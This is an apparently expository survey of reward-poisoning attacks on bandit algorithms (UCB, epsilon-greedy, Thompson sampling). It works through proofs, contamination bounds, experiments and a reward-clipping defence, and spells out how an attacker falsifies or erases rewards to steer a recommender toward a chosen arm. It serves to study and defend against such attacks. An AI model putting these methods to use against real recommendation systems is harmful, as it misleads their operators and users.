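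### An attack for an unknown horizon

Zuo settles the question that Jun and colleagues left open, by making the margin grow with each pull. Whenever UCB pulls a non-target arm for the Nth time, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring the arm's observed average down to

average of the target − 2β(N_A) − 3σ·exp(N)

or leaves the reward alone if the average is already that low. The attack begins with the arm's first pull. (For convenience, the analysis assumes that UCB pulls the target first, so that there is an average to compare with.) The last term is 8.2σ at the first pull, 22σ at the second and 60σ at the third.

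With probability at least 1 − δ, UCB then pulls each non-target arm only O(log log T) times, simultaneously for all T. The proof is by contradiction. Fix a round t and let n = ⌈½ ln ln t⌉. Suppose that UCB has pulled some non-target arm n times and pulls it again in a round t₁ ≤ t.

1. At the nth pull, the attacker placed the arm's average at least 2β + 3σ·exp(n) below the target's average at that time. Since exp(½ ln ln t) = √(ln t), the margin is at least 3σ√(ln t).
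2. UCB has not pulled the arm since, so its observed average has not changed. Its bonus in round t₁ is 3σ√(ln t₁ / n), which is at most 3σ√(ln t).
3. The margin therefore cancels the bonus. The arm's average plus its bonus is no higher than the target's old average minus 2β.
4. The target's average cannot have fallen by more than 2β since then, provided that all the averages stay within their confidence widths. The target also has a bonus of its own, so its total is higher than the other arm's, and UCB would not have chosen the other arm in round t₁.

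The function log log T is almost constant in practice. For a million rounds, ½ ln ln T is 1.3, so the bound is two pulls. It stays at two until round 5 × 10²³.

Zuo again bounds the contamination by multiplying the number of pulls by the reduction in the average. The reduction for a non-target arm is at most D_i + 4β(N) + 3e·σ√(ln T). The extra factor e appears because rounding up the number of pulls can make the margin up to e times larger than necessary. Multiplying by O(log log T) pulls and summing over the arms gives contamination of order Kσ√(log T) + Σ_i D_i, ignoring log log factors.

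In the headline example, the margin would be √8·exp(N), since the bonus is √(8 ln t / N). The figures here omit the 2β allowance, as if the attacker knew the means. The attacker first lowers the better headline's reward by 7.9 units, and UCB does not show that headline again for roughly two thousand rounds. When it does, the attacker subtracts another 34, for a total of about 42, which keeps the headline off the site until about round 10⁴⁷. Because this attacker does not know the horizon, the total is about four times what an attacker would need if they knew the run would last a million rounds.

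### How much contamination is necessary

Zuo also proves a lower bound. Take two arms with normally distributed rewards, standard deviation σ and gap Δ, and let the worse arm be the target. If the attacker's contamination is less than

Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1

then with probability 0.9 UCB pulls the better arm more than T/26 times, for every sufficiently large T. This holds even against an attacker who knows the horizon. The upper and lower bounds therefore grow at the same rate except for the log log factor, which Zuo suggests is the price of not knowing T.

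The proof looks at the last round in which UCB pulls the target. Suppose an attack works, so that UCB pulls the better arm at most T/26 times. The target gets all the other pulls, so its last pull comes late, after round T/2. In that round the target's average plus bonus must be higher than the better arm's. UCB has by then pulled the target more than 25 times as often as the better arm, so the target's bonus is less than a fifth of the better arm's. The target can win the comparison only if its observed average is well above the better arm's, although its true mean is Δ lower. Contamination has to account for the whole discrepancy, apart from estimation error. If UCB has pulled the better arm N times, this gives

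contamination ≥ N·Δ + (a constant) · σ√(N log T)

which is the formula for the attack again, now as a requirement. It is smallest at N = 1. The argument counts contamination on both arms, so raising the target's rewards doesn't get around it.

The printed proof has a small error in its constants. The better arm's bonus is 3σ√(log t / N), and the proof reduces the 3 to 2.8 when it subtracts the target's bonus. The target's bonus can be a fifth as large, so the correct constant is 2.4. The error matters when N is close to T/26, because the allowance for estimation error can then reach about 2.58 on the same scale, which leaves a margin of 0.22 with 2.8 but none with 2.4. For such large N, however, the term N·Δ is nearly proportional to T and far exceeds the shortfall, so the theorem still holds once T is large enough.

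For small N the constant 0.22 is very loose. If UCB has pulled the better arm once, the estimation error is a fixed multiple of σ and the target's bonus is negligible, so the inequality requires close to Δ + 3σ√(log T), which is what the attack with one false reward uses. The stated bound establishes the growth rate but is weak at realistic horizons. With σ = 1, a gap of 1 and a million rounds, it is 0.82 units, and in the headline example it is negative.

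The theorem concerns attacks that hold the better arm below about 4 per cent of the rounds. An attacker who only wants linear regret needs UCB to pull the target in some constant fraction of the rounds, but this weaker goal still takes contamination of the same order. If UCB pulls both arms a constant fraction of the time, the attacker must cancel the gap over a number of pulls proportional to T, which takes linear contamination. If UCB pulls the better arm much less often than the target, the earlier argument about the last pull still applies.

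### Zuo's experiments

Zuo compared the new attack with that of Jun and colleagues on UCB over a million rounds. The two arms had normally distributed rewards, and the target was the worse arm. The experiments covered nine combinations of noise level and gap between the arms' mean rewards, with 20 trials each according to the text and 10 according to the caption of the results. The average contamination was as follows.

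| σ | Gap | Attack of Jun and colleagues | Zuo's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 114.4 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 360.3 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 |

The new attack needed 8 to 69 times less contamination than the older one, and UCB never pulled the better arm more than twice in any trial. The advantage is largest when the gap is large compared with the noise, because the older attack has to offset the gap each of the many times UCB pulls the better arm, while the new attack does so only once or twice.

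A rough calculation approximately reproduces both columns. With a margin of Δ₀ = σ, the older attack would change the rewards from 9 ln T pulls, or about 124, by the gap plus σ each. For σ = 1 and a gap of 1, the total change is 249, against 241.7 in the experiment. The new attack's figures are close to the size of a single change on the arm's first pull, which is the gap plus 3eσ plus 2β(1). With δ = 0.05, that gives 15.4 for the same case, against 15.9 in the experiment.

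Most of the improvement comes from using a large margin, which the older attack could also have used. If the attacker in that version knew the horizon and set Δ₀ to 3σ√(ln T), the contamination for σ = 1 and a gap of 1 would be about 37 instead of 242. A growing margin removes the need to know the horizon. The experiments confirm how contamination depends on the noise and the gap, but they do not test its predicted growth with T because every trial lasted a million rounds.

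These attacks can be easy to detect even when their total contamination is small. In the case with σ = 1 and a gap of 1, honest rewards from the better arm have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while the attacker reports a reward near −15, which even a crude outlier check would catch. Zeng and colleagues raise this objection to the whole line of work, arguing that a system whose feedback consists of clicks or star ratings would filter out such a value or flag it as suspicious. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) still describes Zuo's attacks as near-optimal, but lists them among those that do not keep rewards within a valid range.

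An attacker can make the false rewards less extreme by letting UCB pull the arm more often, but each extra pull adds to the contamination. If the arm's average reward cannot go below 0, the attacker must allow 691 pulls, as in the zeroing attack, and the contamination is again of order log T.

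## UCB when rewards must stay between 0 and 1

When feedback consists of clicks or star ratings, an attacker cannot report a reward below the lowest value on the scale, so it cannot use one hugely negative reward to drive UCB away from an arm.

Under the zeroing attack, UCB returns to the better headline once that headline's bonus exceeds 0.4. After N zeros, this happens at about round

t = exp(0.4² · N / 8) = exp(0.02 · N).

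Each extra zero therefore delays UCB's return to the arm by only 2 per cent, so the attacker needs about 35 more zeros to control a run twice as long.

This calculation gives the contamination needed when the attacker sets rewards to zero. An attacker who mixes large and small alterations or tampers with both arms might need less, but Rangi and colleagues prove that the contamination needed against UCB must still grow like log T. The proofs are in the appendix of the paper's preprint version, *Secure-UCB* (2021), by Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues.

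### UCB never neglects an arm completely

The proof depends on a property that Rangi and colleagues call the conservativeness of UCB. Let t₀ be large enough that t₀ / (ln t₀)² ≥ 36K². Their Lemma 1 states that for every t ≥ t₀, and for every sequence of observed rewards between 0 and 1, UCB pulls each of the K arms at least ln(t/2) times in the first t rounds. This holds even if an attacker chooses every reward. t₀ is about 13,000 rounds with two arms and about 644,000 with ten.

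The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that by round t, UCB has pulled k of the arms fewer than ln(t/2) times each. We call these the neglected arms.

1. Divide the rounds from t/2 to 3t/4 into k·ln(t/2) blocks of equal length. Each block has t / (4k·ln(t/2)) rounds. UCB has pulled the neglected arms fewer than k·ln(t/2) times in total, so in at least one block it pulls none of them.
2. Throughout that block, a neglected arm has an observed average of at least 0 and a bonus of more than √(8 ln(t/2) / ln(t/2)) = √8, or about 2.83.
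3. Any other arm has an average of at most 1. After more than 8 ln(3t/4) pulls its bonus is below 1, so its total is below 2 and UCB prefers a neglected arm. Each of the other K − k arms can therefore fill at most 8 ln(3t/4) + 1 rounds of the block.
4. Together, these arms can fill at most (K − k)(8 ln(3t/4) + 1) rounds. Once t / (ln t)² reaches 36K², the block is longer than that, so UCB must pull a neglected arm in it after all.

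Steps 2 and 3 depend on the limits on rewards. Without a lower limit, step 2 fails. The attacker who reports a reward of −10.1 makes UCB show the better headline only once in a million rounds, whereas the lemma guarantees 14 showings when rewards are bounded.

The lemma is looser than necessary. The product k(K − k) is at most K²/4, so the same proof works with 9K² in place of 36K², and for two arms the guarantee then starts at about 2,100 rounds. The guaranteed number of pulls is also low. Even if the observed reward is always 0 for one arm and 1 for the other, UCB keeps returning to the first until that arm's bonus falls to about 1, which takes about 8 ln t pulls, or 110 in a million rounds. Rangi and colleagues report that Shi and co-authors applied the lemma in 2021 to a problem in which someone needs feedback on every arm from people who have their own preferences about which arm to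 pull.

### From pulls to regret

Theorem 1 has two adjustable numbers, ε between 0 and 1 and α > 0, with αε at most 1/2. Suppose the attacker's contamination never exceeds (ln T)^(1−ε), and the horizon is longer than both t₀^(1/(1−αε)) and exp(4^α). Then the regret of UCB is at most

c₁ · ( T^(1−αε) · max Δ_i + Σ_i ln T / Δ_i )

for some constant c₁, where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms. The exponent 1 − αε is less than 1, so the regret is sublinear and the attack fails.

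To prove this, Rangi and colleagues compare the total contamination C with the number of times N that UCB has pulled an arm. Alterations that add up to C can shift an average of N rewards by at most C/N. The condition T > exp(4^α) guarantees that C is at most (1 − αε) ln T. After round 2T^(1−αε), Lemma 1 guarantees that UCB has pulled every arm more often than that, so C/N is less than 1. A positive number below 1 is smaller than its square root, which gives

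C/N < √(C/N) < √(ln t / N).

UCB's bonus is √8 (about 2.83) times the last expression, so the attacker can cancel only about a third of an arm's bonus, no matter how it uses its budget.

The best arm's index is still at least its average true reward plus 1.83·√(ln t / N). By Hoeffding's inequality, the index falls below the arm's expected reward with probability at most about t^(−6.7) for each possible N. A suboptimal arm's index is at most its average true reward plus 3.83·√(ln t / N). The usual analysis of UCB then holds with different constants, and UCB pulls an arm with gap Δ at most about 32 ln T / Δ² times, plus a small constant. Rangi and colleagues count every round before 2T^(1−αε) as if UCB had chosen the worst arm.

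### Which budgets the theorem covers

Rangi and colleagues say their result covers every budget of o(log T), meaning every budget that becomes negligible compared with log T as T grows. With a fixed ε, Theorem 1 covers slightly less. It applies to √(ln T) and (ln T)^0.99. It does not apply to ln T / ln ln T, which is also o(log T), because that budget eventually exceeds (ln T)^(1−ε) for every fixed ε.

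The proof is stronger than the theorem, however. Its only use for ε and α is to ensure that UCB has pulled each arm more than C times. By Lemma 1 this is true as soon as ln(t/2) is greater than C, which means after round 2e^C (or after t₀, if that is later). For any budget C, the same steps therefore give

regret ≤ max Δ_i · max(t₀, 2e^C) + O(Σ_i ln T / Δ_i).

Linear regret requires 2e^C to be at least a constant fraction of T, so C must be at least ln T minus a constant. No o(log T) budget is therefore enough, and even a budget of 0.9 ln T is too small, because it leaves the regret at order T^0.9.

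The theorem as stated gives the same conclusion if ε shrinks as T grows. If ε is slightly more than ln 2 / ln ln T, the permitted contamination is just under half of ln T. If T is also greater than t₀², the conditions allow αε = 1/2, and the regret is of order √T.

At realistic horizons, the bound is useful only for very small budgets. In the headline example with a million rounds and ten units of contamination, the attacker can spoil at most 2e^10, or about 44,000, rounds, and UCB may then show the worse headline another 11,000 times. The regret is at most about 11,000, compared with almost 200,000 under a successful attack. With 13 units, the attacker can spoil up to 885,000 rounds, and above 13.1 units the bound exceeds the horizon. Zeroing takes 415 units, so the theorem gives no information about budgets between 13.1 and 415 units. Using the theorem to prove that 100 units are too few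 would require a horizon of more than 10⁴³ rounds.

The conditions on α can be even more demanding. For regret of order √T with ε = 0.1, α has to be 5, and T must then exceed exp(4⁵), a number with 445 digits. Rangi and colleagues simulate only the zeroing attack, so their simulations cannot establish how much contamination every attack needs.

### Budgets that hold only on average

Theorem 1 assumes a limit on contamination that holds in every run, whereas the bound for zeroing holds on average over runs. Corollary 1 makes the two comparable by showing that the regret of UCB is still o(T) if the expected contamination is at most (ln T)^(1−ε).

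The proof uses Markov's inequality to show that contamination reaches (ln T)^(1−ε/2) in at most a fraction (ln T)^(−ε/2) of runs. Theorem 1, with ε/2 in place of ε, covers the runs that stay below this level. In the rest, the regret could be as high as T, which adds T / (ln T)^(ε/2) to the bound. This term is only barely sublinear. For ε = 1/2, it is 52 per cent of T at a million rounds and 47 per cent at a billion.

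The printed proof mistakenly replaces the extra term here with T^(1−β), treating β as a positive constant. But β can be at most ε ln ln T / (2 ln T), which shrinks to zero as T grows. The corollary is still correct because the original term is already o(T), but the regret need not be bounded by a power of T with a fixed exponent below 1.

To see why, suppose an attacker decides before the run starts whether to attack, and does so with probability 1/10. If it attacks, it sets the better headline's rewards to zero as before. Otherwise it does nothing. Its expected contamination is about 41 units instead of 415, and the site's expected regret is about 20,500, roughly a tenth of what it would be if the attack were certain. This kind of attacker causes expected regret proportional to its expected contamination times T / ln T.

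No attacker can improve on that by more than a constant factor. By Markov's inequality, the probability that contamination reaches (ln T)/2 is at most twice the expected contamination divided by ln T. Otherwise, the bound in terms of e^C limits regret to order √T once T is large. Linear expected regret therefore requires expected contamination of at least order log T.

### A sharper estimate

Theorem 1 gives a threshold of about 13 units in the headline example because Lemma 1 covers the worst case and does not use the arms' means. A direct argument that includes the target's mean gives a much higher threshold. This argument does not come from a published paper. The most similar one is a step in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, where Zeng and colleagues use the same lower limit on averages to calculate how many fake records an attacker must insert before an algorithm starts running.

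Suppose an attack with sublinear contamination makes UCB pull the target in a constant fraction of all rounds. As in the proof of Zuo's lower bound, consider the last round in which UCB pulls the target. It comes late enough that ln t is close to ln T and the target's bonus is nearly zero. The target's observed average is also close to its true mean μ_A, because a sublinear amount of contamination spread over so many rewards barely changes the average. UCB chose the target over the best arm in that round, so if N is the number of times it has pulled the best arm, then approximately

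observed average of the best arm + √(8 ln T / N) ≤ μ_A.

The observed average cannot be below 0, so N must be at least 8 ln T / μ_A². In the headline example, this means at least 691 pulls, whatever rewards the attacker reports.

The contamination formula from the unlimited case, N·Δ + √(8N ln T), also applies here, because it depends only on how far the attacker has to lower the average. It increases with N, so the attacker spends least when N is as small as possible. Substituting the minimum gives

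contamination ≈ 8μ* ln T / μ_A²,

where μ* is the best arm's mean. For the two headlines, the gap accounts for 138 units and the bonus for 276, a total of about 415 once the pulls are rounded up. This is what zeroing spends. Over long horizons, then, the crudest attack on UCB is also essentially the cheapest one when rewards are bounded. (The total varies by about 13 clicks from run to run, because readers do not click the better headline in exactly 60 per cent of its showings.)

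On a rating scale, the contamination needed depends on how far the averages are above the lowest rating. Suppose a site recommends one of two films, which average 4.2 and 3.4 stars. If one star counts as 0 and five stars as 1, the means are 0.8 and 0.6. To promote the worse film over a million rounds, the attacker has to let UCB recommend the better film about 307 times and change each of its ratings to one star. This takes about 246 units of contamination, or 980 stars. The total is lower than in the headline example, although the gap between the means is the same, because the worse film's average is further above the bottom of the scale.

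Zeroing and the estimate both fail when the target's mean is very close to 0. An attacker might then do better by also raising the target's rewards.

The factor of 8 comes from this version of UCB. With the smaller bonus that Auer and colleagues use, the factor is 2, and an attacker needs about 104 units instead of 415 to mislead UCB. The regret without an attacker also falls, from about 550 to about 140.

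### Other algorithms may need less

Rangi and colleagues conclude that an attack meant to work against every algorithm with logarithmic regret needs contamination of order log T, because UCB is one of those algorithms. This does not mean that each of the others is equally hard to mislead.

Some algorithms have logarithmic regret on every problem without an attacker, but two units of contamination can make their regret linear on some problems. For a contrived example, take UCB with a horizon of a million rounds and have it permanently drop any arm whose first 3,000 rewards are all 1 except for the 1,000th and 2,000th, which are 0. Without an attacker, the probability of this is at most about 6 in 100 million for any reward distribution, so the rule adds at most 0.06 to the expected regret. But if the best arm always gives a reward of 1, an attacker can change those two rewards to 0, and the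 algorithm will abandon the best arm for the rest of the run. The same construction works at every horizon T if √T replaces 1,000 and the other two numbers scale with it.

Nobody would build such an algorithm. The example works because a regret guarantee only restricts what an algorithm does with data that the arms are likely to produce without tampering, and an attacker can produce other data. Lemma 1 holds for every sequence of bounded rewards, so it also describes UCB's behaviour on falsified data.

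### Why log T and √(log T) are both correct

The lower bound appears to contradict the attack by Zuo, which needs contamination of only order √(log T) against UCB. In the headline example, 10.7 units of contamination were enough to control all but one of a million rounds. Under the bound in terms of e^C, the same amount can spoil only about 89,000 rounds, plus the roughly 11,000 that UCB may spend on the worse headline afterwards.

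As Rangi and colleagues point out, Zuo's attacker may report any number as the reward, while theirs must report one between 0 and 1.

Both rates follow from Zuo's lower bound. If UCB pulls the better arm N times during the attack, the bound is N·Δ plus a constant times σ√(N log T). With unbounded rewards, N can be 1, so the bound is of order √(log T). With bounded rewards, N must be at least of order log T, so √(N log T) is also at least of order log T.

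In the headline example, one false reward that uses C units of contamination keeps UCB from showing the better headline until about round exp((C − 0.2)² / 8). If the attacker can only report zeros, the same amount keeps UCB from showing it until about round exp(C/30).

| Horizon | Contamination with one false reward of any size | Contamination with zeros only |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 10.7 | 415 |
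| One billion | 13.1 | 622 |
| One trillion | 15.1 | 829 |

A site with naturally bounded feedback can enforce those bounds by checking each reward before passing it to UCB. If the site replaces a reward of −10.1 with 0, the attacker must go back to erasing clicks one at a time. The check doesn't change any honest rewards when they all fall within the range, as clicks and star ratings do. For rewards with no natural limit, such as the amount a customer spends, a cap would also cut off some honest rewards. Jun and colleagues note that the basic form of UCB often assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and they had to modify it to handle unbounded ones. Their attack and Zuo's both target this modified version.

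## Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling

UCB is deterministic, so an attacker can calculate how long one false reward will keep it from choosing an arm. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling choose partly at random. Zuo's early draft ends by suggesting that this difference makes UCB "perhaps the most easily exploitable algorithm" compared with randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy.

A strong attacker sees each choice before altering the reward, so randomizing the choices doesn't conceal them. Randomization could still increase the contamination needed for an attack if it forces the algorithm to keep testing arms that the attacker wants it to abandon. Epsilon-greedy keeps testing these arms, while Thompson sampling mostly stops. With unlimited alterations, misleading Thompson sampling takes about as much contamination as misleading UCB.

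### The attack on epsilon-greedy

With the usual schedule ε_t = cK/t, epsilon-greedy pulls each arm at random about c ln T times, whatever rewards it has received. The attacker can influence only the other rounds, in which the algorithm picks the arm with the highest average. Jun and colleagues designed an attack that makes it pick the target in every one of them. The rule is the one they use against UCB, with the margin Δ₀ set to zero. Whenever the algorithm pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker lowers the reward by the smallest amount that achieves

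observed average of arm i ≤ average of the target − 2β(N_A).

The attacker needs no further margin because epsilon-greedy compares plain averages, without an exploration bonus. As with UCB, the 2β allowance keeps the target ahead until the algorithm next pulls arm i. The attacker doesn't need to know c or anything else about the exploration schedule.

To bound the contamination, suppose the algorithm has pulled arm i at random N times. The attacker has then lowered its average by at most D_i + β(N) + 3β(N_A), where D_i is again the amount by which the arm's mean exceeds the target's. Multiplying by N gives the total for that arm. The term N·D_i grows like log T, since N is about c ln T. The term N·β(N) grows only like σ√N, apart from a slowly growing factor, and the target's width β(N_A) soon becomes negligible. Adding up the arms gives contamination of order

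(Σ_i D_i) · log T + σK√(log T),

ignoring log log factors, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

For epsilon-greedy, the noise σ appears only in the smaller term. In the attack on UCB with Δ₀ = σ, it multiplies log T, so Jun and colleagues noted that UCB took slightly more contamination to attack than epsilon-greedy. Zuo's later attack on UCB requires less contamination than the attack on epsilon-greedy.

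Jun and colleagues simulated the attack with two arms, normally distributed rewards and an exploration rate of ε_t = 1/t. With a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, epsilon-greedy pulled the target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, and in only 6 rounds without an attacker. Under attack, the better arm got the remaining six pulls. No attacker could have prevented most of these, because at this exploration rate an arm should get its compulsory first pull and about four random ones in 10,000 rounds.

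In 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each, the average contamination grew in proportion to log t, and faster when the gap was larger. With the gap fixed at 1 and more noise, the growth first looked more like √(log t) and approached log t later, as the two terms of the bound predict.

In the headline example, epsilon-greedy with c = 20 shows each headline at random about 220 times over a million rounds, which causes about 44 clicks of regret without an attacker. To promote the worse headline, the attacker has to lower the better one's average by slightly more than 0.2 over the same number of showings, which takes about 45 units of contamination. The two figures are close because each is roughly the gap times the number of random showings.

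### Why one huge false reward saves nothing here

Against UCB, reporting a reward of −10.1 once was enough for a million rounds, because UCB stopped showing the better headline and so collected no honest clicks on it. An attacker could try the same on epsilon-greedy. But the algorithm will still show that headline about 220 times, and each honest reward pulls its average back up. To keep the average below 0.4 until the end, the first false reward would have to be around −44. The attacker can pay the 45 units at once or a little at a time, and the total is the same. (Paying at once does reduce the number of attacks to one, if the attacker knows the horizon.)

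Zuo proves a lower bound along these lines. Take two arms with normally distributed rewards, a gap Δ, and the worse arm as the target, and let epsilon-greedy explore with probability 2c/t. If the attacker's contamination is at most

c · Δ · log T / 6,

then with probability 0.8 the algorithm pulls the better arm more than T/4 times, for every sufficiently large T.

The proof uses the last round in which epsilon-greedy chose the target because its observed average was higher. If the algorithm pulls the better arm at most T/4 times, that round comes after T/2, since random exploration accounts for only about log T of the target's pulls. By then, with high probability, the algorithm has pulled the better arm at random at least ½·c log T times. For the target's average to be higher, the observed averages must be off by a total of at least the gap Δ. Once T is large, sampling error accounts for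 at most two thirds of Δ, so contamination must have shifted the averages by at least Δ/3. Shifting an average of at least ½·c log T rewards by Δ/3 takes contamination of at least c·Δ·log T/6.

The bound and the attack's contamination therefore scale the same way with T, the gap and c. But the theorem holds only for sufficiently large T, and for the two headlines with c = 20, the step about sampling error requires about 10⁹⁶ rounds. At a million rounds, the estimate of 45 units rests on the argument about averages, not on the theorem.

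### Thompson sampling has an exploration bonus too

Liu and Shroff found that a Bayesian algorithm was vulnerable to poisoning when they edited its stored data. They note that it might seem harder to poison because the probability that it chooses a given arm has no simple formula. Zuo gives the corresponding result for an attacker who acts during the run.

In the version that Zuo attacks, which pulls each arm once before it starts sampling, the posterior of an arm with N pulls is centred on the arm's observed average and has variance 1/N. Each draw can be written as

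observed average + Z/√N,

where Z is a fresh standard normal variable. UCB adds b√(ln t / N) in the same place. A single Z is usually small and is negative half of the time, but the algorithm draws a new one every round, and the largest of T such draws is close to √(2 ln T). An arm whose average is √(2 ln T / N) below the target's will therefore probably get no further pulls before round T. In effect, Thompson sampling has an exploration bonus with b = √2, where the UCB of the headline example has b = √8.

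The estimate for UCB also applies here with this value of b, so the contamination is about N·Δ + √(2N ln T), which is again smallest at N = 1. In the headline example, the attacker reports a reward of about −4.9 the first time the algorithm shows the better headline. This takes 5.5 units of contamination on average, about half of what UCB required. The result is less certain than with UCB, because one high draw can make the algorithm show the headline again. The chance of this happening over a million rounds is about 7 per cent, and an attacker who is still present can then alter the new reward as well.

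Zuo's attack does not need to know the horizon. It uses the exponentially growing margin from the attack on UCB, with different constants. Whenever the algorithm pulls a non-target arm for the Nth time, the attacker brings its observed average down to

average of the target − 2β(N_A) − 4·exp(N) − √(8 log(π²K/3δ)).

The last two terms allow for unlucky draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, every draw in every round t stays within ζ(t)/√N of the arm's average, where ζ(t) = √(2 log(π²Kt²/3δ)). (The paper prints N instead of √N, but the proof needs only the weaker bound ζ(t).) The margin must be at least 2ζ(t) because the non-target arm's draw may be too high and the target's too low in the same round. Once the algorithm has pulled an arm about ½ ln ln t times, 4·exp(N) is at least 4√(ln t), and the last two terms add up to at least 2ζ(t).

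So with probability at least 1 − 2δ, Thompson sampling pulls each non-target arm only O(log log T) times. The contamination is of order

K√(log T) + Σ_i D_i + K(σ + 1)√(log(π²K/3δ)),

again ignoring log log factors. Only the first term grows with T.

### The least contamination that can mislead Thompson sampling

The last-pull argument fails for Thompson sampling, because a lucky draw can make it pull the target even when the target's average is lower. The proof of Zuo's lower bound instead traces how an attack with too little contamination fails. It again assumes two arms with normally distributed rewards, with contamination of at most Δ + 0.1√(log T).

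1. After N pulls of the better arm, this contamination can put its average at most 0.1√(log T)/N below the target's. The standard deviation of its draw is 1/√N, so the deficit is never more than 0.1√(log T) standard deviations.
2. In each round between T/5 and T/2, the algorithm therefore pulls the better arm with probability of at least T^(−0.1). That gives at least T^0.8 pulls in this period, with high probability.
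3. The same contamination is now spread over at least T^0.8 rewards and barely moves the average. In the second half of the run, the algorithm pulls the better arm with probability above 0.4 in each round.

For large enough T, the better arm gets more than T/10 pulls with probability 0.81. The printed proof uses the arms' true means in place of their average true rewards and does not allow for sampling error. That error is at most a fixed number of standard deviations for any T, so √(log T) eventually exceeds it and the theorem still holds.

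The constant in the bound is loose, as it is for UCB. In the headline example, the bound is 0.57 units at a million rounds, about a tenth of what the attack with one false reward uses.

### Noise affects the two algorithms differently

The contamination needed to attack UCB includes a √(log T) term multiplied by σ, but for Thompson sampling that term has no factor of σ. The attacker has to overcome the algorithm's exploration, which in Zuo's setup depends on σ only for UCB. UCB's bonus is 3σ√(ln t / N), so it explores more when rewards are noisier. The Thompson sampler uses variance 1/N whatever the noise, so it explores as if σ were 1. Noise still makes the target's mean harder to estimate, which is why σ remains in a term for Thompson sampling that does not grow with T.

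Liu and Shroff study a Thompson sampler with variance σ²/N. Its effective bonus is σ√(2 ln T / N), so by the same estimate the contamination would scale with σ, as it does for UCB.

Zuo tested the attack on Thompson sampling in the same nine settings as the attack on UCB, also over a million rounds. As with UCB, Thompson sampling never pulled the better arm more than twice. The table lists the average contamination for both algorithms.

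| σ | Gap | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 16.8 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 30.7 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

Thompson sampling needed ten times as much contamination as UCB in the first row and less than UCB in the last three. With σ = 0.1, it explores as though the rewards were ten times noisier than they are. This extra exploration makes it harder to attack but wastes pulls when there is no attacker.

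The cost calculated for a single alteration on the arm's first pull closely matches the last column, as it did for UCB, but only with smaller constants than those in the printed attack. The printed rule would give about 17.8 in the first row. The paper's cost calculation replaces the last two terms with 2.9·exp(N) and 2√(log(π²K/3δ)), which gives 13.0 at δ = 0.05, exactly the figure in the table. The experiments probably used this older version of the attack. With these constants, the costs of attacking the two algorithms cross at a noise level of about 1.5.

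### Which algorithm is the most expensive to attack

When the attacker can report any number as the reward, epsilon-greedy requires the most contamination over long horizons, of order log T, while UCB and Thompson sampling require about √(log T). All of these rates have matching lower bounds, up to log log factors.

The difference arises from whether rewards influence how much the algorithm explores. UCB and Thompson sampling explore an arm less when its average is far below the leading arm's, so an attacker who makes the average extremely low also cuts off the uncorrupted rewards that would correct it. Epsilon-greedy explores on a fixed schedule, so it keeps collecting uncorrupted rewards from that arm. Randomness alone can't explain the difference, since Thompson sampling is randomised too.

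The ranking is by growth rate, and a small c can hide that growth for a long time. With ε_t = 1/t, as in the simulations by Jun and colleagues, each arm gets only about seven random pulls in a million rounds. If the gap is 0.1, closing it on those pulls takes less than one unit of reward contamination, excluding the allowance for noise.

Algorithms that explore much more take much more contamination to mislead. In *adversarial bandit* problems, the rewards follow no fixed distribution, and algorithms for them typically have regret that grows like a power of T. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that any attack that works against every algorithm with regret of order T^α needs contamination of at least order T^α against some of them. The proof uses a lower bound on how often Exp3, a randomised algorithm of this kind, chooses each arm. With α = 1/2, the contamination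 would have to grow at least as fast as √T, which is far faster than log T.

### Bounded rewards remove the advantage of epsilon-greedy

When observed rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can no longer make an arm's average arbitrarily low. Rangi and colleagues proved that attacking UCB then requires contamination of order log T. The restriction doesn't change how hard epsilon-greedy is to attack, because the attacker only ever had to lower the better headline's average from 0.6 to just under 0.4, which takes erasing about a third of its clicks.

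Zeroing also works against epsilon-greedy, even when the target's mean is too low for the algorithm's regret guarantee and the general proof doesn't apply. Once the target has received one click, its average is above 0 while every other arm's is exactly 0, so the algorithm picks the target in every non-random round. The attacker then erases only the clicks other arms receive in random rounds, about 133 in the headline example.

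Against Thompson sampling, an attacker who can only zero out rewards can at best hold the better headline's average at 0, 0.4 below the target's. After N zeros, the algorithm shows that headline in a given round with probability P(Z > 0.4√N), which falls roughly like exp(−0.08N). Summing the expected waiting times gives about 110 showings of that headline in a million rounds, with about 66 clicks erased.

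The following estimates compare the three algorithms on the main example, for an attacker who knows the means and the horizon.

| Algorithm | Any reward allowed, one million rounds | Any reward allowed, one billion | Rewards from 0 to 1, one million | Rewards from 0 to 1, one billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB with b = √8 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 415 | 622 |
| Thompson sampling with variance 1/N | 5.5 | 6.6 | 66 | 116 |
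| Epsilon-greedy with c = 20 | 45 | 72 | 45 | 72 |

With bounded rewards, epsilon-greedy takes the least contamination to attack in this example. That order depends on tuning, because all three amounts now grow like log T and differ only in their constants. For epsilon-greedy to take as much contamination as this UCB, c would have to be about 240.

The target's mean also matters. If the worse headline earned 0.05 instead of 0.4, the earlier estimate implies that UCB would show the better one about 44,000 times under zeroing, and the attacker would have to erase about 26,000 clicks. Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker would still erase only about 133, plus a few at the start while both averages are 0. This is because UCB tests arms more when their averages are similar, while epsilon-greedy's exploration rate doesn't depend on the averages.

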